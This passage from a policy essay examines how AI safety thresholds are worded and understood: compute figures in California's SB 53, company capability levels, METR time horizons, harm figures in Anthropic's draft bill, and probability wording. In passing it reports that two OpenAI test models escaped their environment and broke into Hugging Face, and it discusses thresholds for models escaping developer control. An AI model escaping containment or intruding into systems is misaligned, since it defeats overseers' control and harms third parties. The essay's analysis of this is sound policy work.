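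The ambiguity is built into SB 53. The statute defines a "frontier model" purely by compute, but it also tells the California Department of Technology to check whether the definition still applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Those can be different models. If McCandlish was counting the same stages of training as the statute does, some of the most capable models of 2026 are not "frontier models" under California law. (Anthropic could still be a frontier developer, since one model above the figure is enough, and McCandlish said only that *most* were below it.)

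"A hundred times below the frontier" is also a poor description of the gap for lay readers, who may well take it to mean "a hundred times weaker". The disclosure about Claude is a good counterexample to that reading, because models with less than a tenth of the compute that Sacks attributed to the frontier were among those advancing it.

Neither side's numbers are easy to check. Most companies keep their compute totals private for competitive reasons, so any figure for the industry's largest runs rests partly on estimates. Anthropic has said that its training is more efficient than its competitors', but McCandlish acknowledged that the company can't see their data. Both men were also arguing for a position. Sacks wanted to keep smaller developers out of the rules, and McCandlish was defending the 10^25 figure that Anthropic has recommended since June. McCandlish added that this figure would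 probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because it would bring more Claude models under regulation. That counts against the suspicion that Anthropic chose the number to burden its rivals, but it doesn't answer Sacks's point about fixed costs.

### The same figure means something different each year

The deeper cause of the dispute, beyond vocabulary, is that the compute needed for a given level of ability is falling. If it keeps falling by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate that MIRI cites, a level that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/3^*t* in *t* years, and a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations will correspond to a higher level of ability every year.

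The table applies the threefold estimate from October 2023, the date of Executive Order 14110.

| October of | Compute needed to match a 10^26 model from 2023 | 2023 compute that 10^26 operations are now worth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2024 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^27 |

On this estimate, the threshold would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^24 by October 2026 to keep covering models as capable as those the 2023 order would have covered. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25, which Sacks considers far too low, is well above that and would cover only models more capable than those at Biden's threshold three years earlier. This holds only if compute requirements fell by more than about 2.15-fold a year, which amounts to tenfold over three years. At twofold a year, the equivalent threshold would be 1.25 × 10^25,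 and Anthropic's figure would be slightly stricter than Biden's.

MIRI suspects the rate is already higher than threefold, and McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. *Beyond FLOPs*, a legal article from 2026, argues that gains in training efficiency may make FLOP thresholds less relevant to regulators' goals.

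Meanwhile, developers are using more compute. A start-up whose training runs grew fourfold a year, as the largest runs do, would go from 10^24 to 10^25 operations in about 20 months. Sacks could therefore be right that a threshold of 10^25 would "eventually" cover many companies that are far from the frontier. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to SB 53, calls this effect "scope creep".

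The two trends make a fixed threshold out of date in opposite ways. People who worry about the burden on small companies come to see it as too low, because more and more ordinary developers cross it, while people who worry about danger come to see it as too high, because models below it become more capable. A legislator who hears only that the threshold is "out of date" can't tell whether to raise or lower it.

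### The Hugging Face intrusion and California's review

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 did not cover the incident.

People have explained that gap differently. McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10^26 figure alone. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the intrusion did not meet the law's reporting threshold, which depends on what happened, not on how much compute the model took. OpenAI's proposal concerned timing and asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

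These explanations call for different remedies. If the law failed because the models were still in testing, lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would not have helped. The word "threshold" adds to the confusion. A reader who knows that SB 53 has a threshold of 10^26, and then hears that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", will naturally assume that the models were too small. Writing "compute threshold" or "incident-reporting threshold" prevents this mistake.

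Newsom's September order led to a review by California's Government Operations Agency, which the state published on 18 November. The main recommendations, as announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include no new compute figure. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors.

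Testing during training would address the gap that OpenAI identified. Standards for all companies would also make the compute threshold less important, because small models would no longer be exempt from every rule. California could still use a compute figure to decide which developers face extra duties. But it would be harder to argue that the threshold separates dangerous models from safe ones, because the state would clearly not be treating smaller models as safe.

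SB 53 separately requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether and how to update the law's definitions, including the compute threshold. The department can't change the threshold itself, so even if it concludes that 10^26 is too high, the figure stays in place until the Legislature amends the law. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but legislators replaced that power with the yearly recommendations, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The EU can change its threshold more quickly because Article 51 of the AI Act lets the European Commission amend it as technology develops, for example when algorithms improve.

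### Why regulators still use compute

The best argument for a compute threshold is that the alternatives also have problems, particularly when a regulator has to decide whom to regulate. A developer can work out how much compute a training run will take before it starts, but can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology, when it reviews the definitions, to weigh whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on the first two, but less well on verification as long as companies keep their totals secret. McCandlish's disclosure was news because such disclosures are rare.

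Newsom convened an expert group after his 2024 veto. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), cautiously favored compute, saying that training compute thresholds may be the "most attractive option" for policymakers, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). LawAI, a research institute that commented on the group's work, agreed that compute thresholds were preferable for now to developer-based ones, provided that regulators combined them with other measures. It said that a threshold should be clear, measurable, verifiable and correlated with the risk in question. It also argued that any threshold will inevitably become obsolete, so lawmakers should make quick and regular updates a central part of the design.

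A correlation between compute and danger is enough to justify using a threshold as a filter that selects models for closer scrutiny, but not to conclude that every model above it is dangerous. Critics and defenders often seem to be discussing different rules because they don't always have the same use in mind. When a critic points out that some large models are harmless, as Heim and Koessler would expect, a defender who thinks of the threshold as a filter can agree and still support it.

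Even a threshold used only as a filter will miss the models it exists to find if efficiency gains move the most capable models below it. Policymakers would then have to lower the threshold or add another test. McCandlish wants rules that are also based on what models can do and how much they speed up AI research.

Sacks raises the other objection, that being examined costs money. A low threshold is cheap only if the duties are light or fall on companies that can afford them. SB 53 addresses this with a revenue test that reserves the heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million, a figure legislators raised from $100 million while the bill was in progress. With a revenue test to protect small companies, legislators can set the compute figure for safety reasons alone. According to IT之家, Anthropic's recommendation of 10^25 also concerns large developers, so the disagreement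 with Sacks may come down to how a federal bill defines "large".

### Wording that keeps the filter meaning

A writer who wants readers to understand a threshold as a filter can start with what the developer has to do. "Developers must publish safety information about models trained with more than 10^26 operations" describes a duty. "California's danger limit for AI is 10^26 operations" describes a verdict, and a false one. "Safety cutoff", "safe level" and "limit" all have the same fault. A fuller description of SB 53 for a general reader might run:

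In California, developers must publish safety information about any new model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). This figure determines which models get a closer look, but it doesn't reliably separate dangerous models from harmless ones. The state must review it every year because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computing.

An editor is most likely to cut the third sentence, but it does the most to prevent undue alarm about large models and false reassurance about small ones. If there is room for only a few words, "models large enough to need a closer look" conveys that the threshold is a filter better than "dangerous models" or "frontier models" does.

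"Frontier" can refer to the largest training runs or to the most capable models, so it is clearer to name the one intended. Sacks's claim then becomes "10^25 is about a hundredth of the compute in the largest training runs", and McCandlish's becomes "some of the most capable models of 2026 took less than 10^26 operations". A legislator can accept both statements and then ask which group a bill should cover.

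The easiest way to convey that a threshold will need revision is to attach a date to it. Economists write "in 2025 dollars" because a dollar buys less each year. The same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, so a threshold can be written as "10^26 operations, the figure set in 2025 and due for review by January 2027." The dates prepare readers for a change. Without that warning, people who read the threshold as a verdict on danger may take a cut from 10^26 to 10^25 as an admission that the old figure was a mistake, or as news that smaller models have suddenly become dangerous. The announcement of a new figure should state both the direction of the change and the reason for it: "The threshold is going down because models of this size can now do what only larger ones could do before."

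These suggestions are based on reasoning about the two readings, not on an experiment, but a simple experiment could test them. Researchers could show one group the "safety cutoff" wording and another the description above, then ask both whether a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is safe. The correct answer is that they can't tell from the threshold.

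## Thresholds stated as capabilities or as amounts of harm

Unlike a compute threshold, a capability threshold usually has a short label, such as "Critical", and a description of who could do what with the model's help. A headline has room for the label but rarely for the description.

### How companies write capability thresholds

The table gives one threshold from each of three companies. It quotes Anthropic's April 2026 clarification of its threshold on AI research. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) explains the company's top level for cybersecurity in plain words. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation. The last column also draws on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's policy.

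| Company and label | Description | What the company must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: AI R&D threshold | AI is "doubling the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities" | Pursue the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap |
| OpenAI: Critical (cybersecurity) | The model can find and exploit unknown security flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step" | Put safeguards in place during development, even if it has no plans to release the model |
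| Google DeepMind: Critical Capability Level (harmful manipulation) | Someone could misuse the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", causing severe harm | Show, before an outside release, how it has reduced the risk to a manageable level |

The same label can mean different levels of risk at different companies. OpenAI has a High level below Critical, and it must hold back a model that reaches High until it has dealt with the risks. Google DeepMind calls each of these thresholds a "Critical Capability Level", and in April 2026 it added "Tracked Capability Levels" for less extreme risks. A journalist who calls one model from each company "critical" may be comparing OpenAI's top level with a Google DeepMind level closer to OpenAI's High.

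Anthropic's numbers cause a different problem, because the company has used them both for levels of ability, such as "AI R&D-4", and for sets of protections, such as "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3). Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could release a model that had crossed a capability threshold after putting the ASL-3 safeguards in place and doing a follow-up assessment. So "Anthropic's new model is at level 3" could refer to the model's dangerous abilities or to the safeguards against them.

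Even a full description can be ambiguous. Anthropic's AI R&D threshold originally referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. If researchers became twice as productive but had no more chips to work with, progress would less than double, so a model could pass the threshold on the second reading but not the first. Anthropic reworded the threshold to make clear that it meant progress.

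### Processed meat and the meaning of a category

Readers can misunderstand what a category measures, as the processed-meat scare of 2015 showed. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) sorts substances by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. Group 1, for substances with sufficient evidence, includes processed meat, tobacco smoke and asbestos. Many people took the shared category to mean that bacon was as dangerous as cigarettes.

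But by the agency's own figures, each 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily raised the risk of bowel cancer by about 18%, which would take a 5% lifetime risk to 5.9%. The World Health Organization, IARC's parent body, also cited estimates that diets high in processed meat caused about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide, compared with about a million from tobacco. It explained alongside these numbers that the category did not measure the size of the danger, but this did not prevent the alarm that Cerda-Mardini and colleagues describe.

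Toxicologists separate hazard, the ability to cause harm, from risk, which also depends on how likely and how large the harm is. A capability threshold is closer to a measure of hazard. When OpenAI announced that Astra had met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, it was describing what the model could do with the right tools and access. Whether Astra endangers anyone also depends on who can use it and how well the safeguards work.

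Suppose one model can break into 90% of the systems an attacker tries, but its safeguards stop 99% of attempts at misuse. A weaker model can break into only 30%, but its safeguards stop only 50% of attempts. An attacker would succeed 0.9% of the time with the stronger model and 15% of the time with the weaker one. The stronger model would have the more alarming label, even though the weaker one is more dangerous in practice.

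Unlike IARC's categories, AI labels can also mix ability with strength of evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. The company had already promised to write a report on sabotage risks for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, without waiting to establish whether the model had crossed the threshold. A safeguard may therefore mean that a company has found a dangerous ability or only that it can't rule one out. A hurried editor could easily shorten "has reached", "may have reached" and "we are treating it as if it had reached" to "reached", although the three statements mean different things.

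### Scales for asteroids, nuclear accidents and terrorism

Other fields have used ordered scales with the public for decades. In 1999, astronomers adopted the Torino scale, which rates the danger from an asteroid on a scale of 0 to 10 by combining the probability of a collision with its energy. Levels 2 to 4 were originally headed "events meriting concern". This was a poor description, since further observation nearly always shows such objects to be harmless. In 2005, astronomers changed the heading to "meriting attention by astronomers". They also added a statement to the lower levels that new observations would most likely bring the rating down to 0.

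The new wording applied to the asteroid 2024 YR4, which reached level 3 in January 2025. Its estimated chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 peaked at about 3% in February. Within days, further observations had lowered it to level 0, as readers of the level 3 description would have expected. It's unclear from this episode how many people read the description, but those who did had less reason to see the reversal as a mistake. AI companies could also state what usually happens after a threshold is reached, though in their case the next model will usually be more capable.

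The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale runs up to 7, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. In April 2011 Japan raised its rating of the Fukushima accident from 5 to 7, the same as Chernobyl, and headlines around the world compared the two. But the Japanese regulator estimated that Fukushima had released about a tenth as much radioactive material as Chernobyl. They received the same rating because the scale has no level 8. OpenAI's top level, Critical, also has no upper limit, so a model that barely qualifies gets the same label as a later one that is far more capable.

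Even regular users of a scale may misjudge the distance between levels. *A user perspective on the avalanche danger scale* (Morgan, Haegeli and colleagues, 2023) surveyed more than 3,000 people who ski, climb or ride in North America's backcountry. They most commonly thought that danger rises by equal steps across the five levels, whereas avalanche scientists think it rises much faster towards the top. These people had a strong personal reason to understand the scale, so a legislator who sees "level 4" once in a briefing will probably do no better, and will make much the same mistake as readers who think 10^26 is only slightly more than 10^25.

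The colour-coded terror alerts that the United States introduced in 2002 failed because they gave the public too little information. The scale had five colours, from green to red, but the national level never dropped below yellow ("elevated"), so the two lowest colours were never used. When the level rose to orange, the public learned that they should be more vigilant, but seldom what the threat was or what they should do. A 2009 review for the Department of Homeland Security judged the system poor at giving the public useful and credible information. The department replaced it in 2011 with alerts that describe a particular threat, recommend steps to take and carry an expiry date.

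These cases suggest that a level is usable when its meaning stays fixed and it comes with an action. AI companies have had trouble with both. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with existing expert support, while the new one covers models that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, and the new wording may well describe the danger better, but a reader comparing "below the threshold" in April with "below the threshold" in June should know that the wording changed in between. OpenAI has a similar problem across documents, since its *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that the company's other framework may define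 catastrophic risk differently.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework required safeguards for a Critical model during development, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from that year, pointed out that the company had not yet specified them. This omission mattered little until a model came close to the threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was revising the framework after Astra neared the cybersecurity threshold, and that new monitoring would add about 20% in computing overhead. For more than a year, then, the public could look up the definition of "Critical" but not exactly how OpenAI would respond to a model that met it.

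Anthropic commits to firmer actions at some thresholds than at others. GovAI's analysis lists definite protections against chemical and biological weapons, including filters, access controls and security measures. At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic commits only to pursuing goals. The statement "Anthropic's model has passed a safety threshold" would be accurate in both cases, but a legislator deciding whether voluntary rules are enough needs to know which threshold the model passed.

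### METR's time horizon

Another way to make a model's ability understandable is to express it in hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, does this with its "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, not how long the model takes.

METR first has human experts do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has the model attempt the same tasks. Since success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, METR can fit a curve to the results and find the length at which the model's predicted success rate is 50%. If *h* is the time horizon and *t* is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

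success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *k* determines how steeply success falls. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, METR estimated a horizon of about an hour at 50% success and about 15 minutes at 80%. That fourfold gap corresponds to a *k* of about 1. With the same *k*, a model with a four-hour horizon would do as follows:

| Time a skilled person needs | Model's success rate |
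|---|---|
| 2.4 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

An AI model's "time horizon" measures the human labour it can replace at a 50% success rate. Thomas Kwa of METR explained this in a January 2026 note to correct the misreading that a model with a four-hour time horizon works unsupervised for four hours and then stops. The model often finishes a four-hour task much faster than a person would. The figure also doesn't mean that the model can reliably do anything that takes a person less than four hours. In this example, it fails one in five of the tasks that take a person an hour, and an employer who needed it to succeed 99% of the time would have to limit it to tasks that take a person two or three minutes.

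A time horizon also applies only to the kind of work that METR tested. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, with results that a computer can score, and models have much shorter horizons in some other fields, such as operating a computer by looking at the screen. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people who are new to the project. It found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems. A task that METR rates at four hours might therefore take an experienced employee less than an hour, so "AI can now do half a day of your work" would considerably exaggerate the result.

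The estimates are also much less precise than they look. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, an elevenfold range. "About five hours, but possibly anywhere from two to twenty" is a fairer summary than a figure to the minute.

Still, hours are much easier to grasp than a label, and companies have used similar units in their own thresholds. Anthropic's first policy referred to "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours". OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement is roughly the point where a model helps researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. But a threshold in hours also needs a success rate. The model in the table completes eight-hour tasks a third of the time, so it would meet a one-third standard but not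 an 80% one. A complete sentence for a general reader would be: "On software tasks that take a skilled newcomer about four hours, the model succeeds about half the time."

### More than 50 people or more than $1 billion

The Frontier Model Forum describes outcome-based thresholds, which start from the harm. A company names an intolerable outcome, lists ways someone could use a model to cause it, and tests whether the model could uniquely enable any of them. Harm thresholds in law are simpler to state.

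Anthropic's leaked draft bill, whose compute threshold Sacks criticised, refers to both capabilities and amounts of harm. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft's definition, quoted in Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), also requires the harm to arise "from a single incident", so a model that contributed to a thousand separate deaths over a year would not qualify.

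Many people read the number as an allowance for harm. The bluntest example is Truthdig's headline, *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths wouldn't be a problem. The subheading of Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported critics' complaint about "acceptable body counts", although the article explained that the figures refer to anticipated harm. Civic Shout's petition *Tell Congress* opened by asking how many people should have to die before the government can act, but acknowledged two paragraphs later that the draft refers to predicted harm, not actual deaths.

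Other headlines changed the likelihood. *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model* (Wilkins, 2026) described a model "poised to kill" more than 50 people, which sounds close to certain and omits the serious injuries. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026) kept the injuries but presented the figure as a definition of catastrophe, without mentioning risk. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), a Bloomberg story in the Deccan Chronicle, kept nearly everything in one clause, saying the government could block a model if there was an imminent risk that it would kill or injure over 50 people, or do damage worth over $1 billion.

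A court could act before anyone died, so the "allowance" reading is wrong about what the number measures, but it is partly right about the effect. The draft would stop other federal agencies from suspending a model, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that it would stop state legislatures and courts from doing so on grounds of catastrophic risk. This blocking power would therefore not cover a model that endangered 40 people, and some of the alternatives would be gone. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the threshold would not free companies from liability or restrict the government's other tools.

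Cimino also said that the figures came directly from California law. There they help define the catastrophic risks that large developers must assess and plan for, whereas Anthropic's draft uses them to limit the government's power. A third use is in an Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would protect developers from liability if their AI killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or did over $1 billion of damage to property (Fortune, 2026). Lowering the number of people to 10 would make California's rule stricter on companies and give the government more power under Anthropic's draft, but it would extend companies' protection in Illinois. Readers therefore need to know what happens above a harm threshold to tell whether a low one is cautious or lax.

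Familiar units also leave open how likely the harm must be. Imagine a model with a 90% chance of seriously injuring 40 people, and another with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million. On average, the model in the first case would injure 36 people and the one in the second would kill 1,000. The draft's blocking power could never apply to the model that threatens 40. For the one that threatens a million, everything would depend on whether a judge considered 1 in 1,000 a "material" and "imminent" risk, and the draft gives no probability for either word. (Some industries do set probability limits, but AI law so far has little to compare with them.)

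"Imminent" makes this harder because it is mainly about time. It covers a 5% chance of an attack tomorrow but not a near-certain attack in three years. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments, and The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* quoted its standard as a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". A risk could be significant for years without being imminent, so the change from "significant" to "imminent" may matter more than whether the threshold is 50 people or 100.

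Court procedure would also affect how certain the government needed to be. According to Hashim, the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case, and the judge would decide without deferring to the department or the independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

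*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute that is largely about whether it is worse to block a model wrongly or to fail to block a dangerous one. Cimino compared the government's power to block a model with emergency action on workplace and chemical dangers, and wanted courts to apply a meaningful standard because the government could abuse that power. Mowshowitz answered that some AI disasters can't be undone, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. Someone who shares Cimino's worry will want a high probability of harm before a model is blocked, while someone who shares Mowshowitz's will accept a low one, even if both accept 50 people as the measure of harm. Cimino also said it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds, and Mowshowitz thought complaints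 that they were too high were valid.

An accurate short account of Anthropic's draft has to give the amounts of harm and mention that the draft sets no probability for them. It could read, "Under Anthropic's draft, a court could block an AI model before anyone is hurt if there is an imminent risk that it will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The draft does not state how likely that harm must be, so a judge would have to decide whether a 1% chance is enough."

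## Probability in words and in numbers

A judge applying Anthropic's draft bill would have to decide how probable a "material" risk is, because the draft attaches no number to the word. Some institutions that advise governments have tried to settle such questions in advance by publishing scales that assign each probability word a numerical range. The best known is from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Psychologists have tested it on thousands of lay readers and found that they mostly don't interpret the words as the panel intends.

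### The IPCC scale and its overlapping ranges

| Phrase | Range in the 2001 report | Range under the 2010 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Over 99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–99% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–90% | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not (2001: "medium likelihood") | 33–66% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 10–33% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 1–10% | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% | 0–1% |

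In 2001 the IPCC's probability ranges did not overlap, so an event with a 95% chance was only "very likely". The panel's authors now follow the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), under which the same event is both "likely" and "very likely". If they are confident that a probability is above 66% but can't say how far above, they can therefore write "likely" without ruling out 95%.

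An ordinary reader who hears that rain is "likely" tomorrow assumes that the forecaster would have said "very likely" if the chance were 95%. Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012), in *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, suspected that most people would find the IPCC's overlapping ranges for the two terms counterintuitive and confusing, although they had no data on this. The IPCC's 2007 report had been even less clear, because its table defined "likely" as "> 66%" without giving an upper limit.

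The overlap would do the most harm at the bottom of the IPCC's scale, where many estimates of AI catastrophe lie. "Unlikely" covers probabilities from 0 to 33%. If a government report on AI used this scale and called a catastrophe unlikely, the word could mean a chance of 30% or one in a million, and hardly anyone would want the same policy for both.

### How lay readers interpret the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the probability they thought the authors meant, and the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the words, and another could click a button to open the IPCC's table. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside the word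 in every sentence, either the official range or a narrower one inside it.

When a sentence gave no numbers, readers interpreted the probability words as closer to 50% than their official meanings. A quarter of readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, though it officially means more than 90%. The median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Printing a numerical range beside the word lowered those medians to 24% and 17%, respectively, and cut the share of estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%.

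The wording of the sentences may explain some of the trouble with the low terms. Three of the six sentences that used "unlikely" or "very unlikely" also contained a "not", as in the statement that heat waves are very unlikely *not* to become more frequent. A reader who missed the double negative would have given a high number where the researchers expected a low one.

However, the pattern held in a much larger study, published in 2014 by Budescu, Por, Broomell and Smithson, which covered 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, puts the total at almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, people read the IPCC's statements as closer to 50% than intended. When the statements used only words, with the numerical ranges in a separate table as in the IPCC's own reports, 27% of estimates fell within the official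 range, compared with 40% when the range appeared beside the word. Putting the range beside the word also made the words' meanings more similar across languages, which would matter for an international agreement on AI.

Still, 40% is low for people who had been given the answer. Motivated reasoning is one explanation. In the 2012 study, a survey of Americans, people's interpretations varied with their ideology and their views on climate change, but the benefit of adding numbers did not. The notation may also contribute. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which readers' interpretations shifted less towards 50% when they saw both ends of a range, such as 66–100%, than when they saw only "> 66%".

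### The American intelligence standard

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar test on a scale without overlaps, taken from ICD 203, a directive that American intelligence agencies follow. It defines "very unlikely" as 5–20%, "unlikely" as 20–45%, "likely" as 55–80% and "very likely" as 80–95%. The researchers gave 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, eight statements from published American intelligence reports. One group saw only the words, and a second saw the range in brackets after the word. A third could click through to the full table, and a fourth could hover over the word to see the range.

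The main measure was how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 points (from 5 to 15) and together span 19 (from 1 to 20), so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%. The average overlap was 32% for people who saw only words and 66% for people who saw the range in brackets. The table and the mouse-over note barely raised it, to 39% and 40%.

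One reason is that fewer than half of those who could click or hover for a definition ever did so, and those who opened the table did so for an average of only two of the eight statements. But even among people who used these aids at least once, the overlap reached only 44% with the table and 49% with the mouse-over note. Defining "unlikely" in an annex to an AI risk report will probably do very little to change how readers interpret the word.

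A simpler measure, the share of readers' best estimates that fell within the official range, allows a comparison across studies:

| Study and scale | Words alone | Separate table | Mouse-over note | Range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2012 (IPCC) | 21% | 19% | Not tested | 30% |
| 24 countries, 2014 (IPCC) | Not tested | 27% | Not tested | 40% |
| Wintle and colleagues, 2019 (ICD 203) | 59% | 64% | 65% | 82% |

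The American ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are wider than the IPCC's and closer to ordinary usage, so readers who haven't been told the ranges are more likely to guess a number inside them. The higher figures in the last row therefore don't show that intelligence reports are clearer than climate reports. The gain from printing the range is more reliable because it appears in every study.

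The result is also limited, because the people in the brackets group had to say what the authors meant by a word with the authors' definition printed next to it. Their answers show that they noticed and accepted the numbers, but don't show that they remembered them later or would have made a better decision.

Readers don't always interpret probability words as closer to 50% than intended. In Wintle and colleagues' study, they did so for words at the ends of the scale, but they took "likely" to mean about 73–75%, in the upper part of its official range. In the 2012 American survey, the average for "likely" was 54%. Because samples can differ this much, a writer can't correct for the bias by choosing a slightly stronger word.

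### Severe events and discounted warnings

A word's meaning also depends on the event it describes. In *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, Patt and Schrag (2003) gave 152 science students in Boston a weather forecast about either a devastating hurricane or a few early snow flurries. Half of the students played the forecaster and chose a word for a 10% chance, and they tended to pick stronger words for the hurricane. The other half heard that the event was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and chose a numerical range. Their most common answer was 10–33% for the snow but 1–10% for the hurricane.

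In everyday talk, speakers exaggerate the chance of a disaster and listeners make allowance for it, so the two habits roughly cancel out. A fixed scale upsets this balance because the IPCC must use the same word for a 10% chance of any event, however terrible, while readers who don't know that go on discounting. Patt and Schrag concluded that people would underestimate the most serious risks. If the same happens with AI, an official who applies a fixed scale correctly will lead readers to underestimate the chance of a catastrophe more than that of, say, a rise in online fraud. Putting a number beside the word should reduce this effect, although the experiment didn't include that format.

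### "Unlikely" and "a small probability"

Two phrases can stand for the same probability but give readers different impressions. Psychologists call a phrase negative if it points towards the event not happening ("unlikely", "the likelihood is low") and positive if it points towards it happening ("a small probability", "a chance"). The IPCC, like many other organisations, prescribes negative phrases for low probabilities.

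Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, compared negative phrases such as "unlikely" with positive ones such as "a small probability" in eight experiments with 4,150 people. In the first, readers put "unlikely" at 19% on average and "a small probability" at 15%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But when they had to complete the sentence "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because …", 91% chose a reason why it would stay dry, such as its distance from the river. Only 43% did so when the sentence used "a small probability" instead.

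Negative wording also made scientists seem to disagree, possibly because people often use "unlikely" to contradict someone. In the second experiment, 48% of readers thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with the other scientists in a discussion, compared with 22% when the scientist said there was "a small possibility" of it. People also use "unlikely" for outcomes that the evidence doesn't support at all. When asked to name an "unlikely" rise in sea level from a chart of model results, 60% picked a value that none of the models had produced, compared with 11% when the wording was "a small possibility".

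A later experiment added a numerical version and attributed all the statements to the IPCC. About 800 British adults each read one of them.

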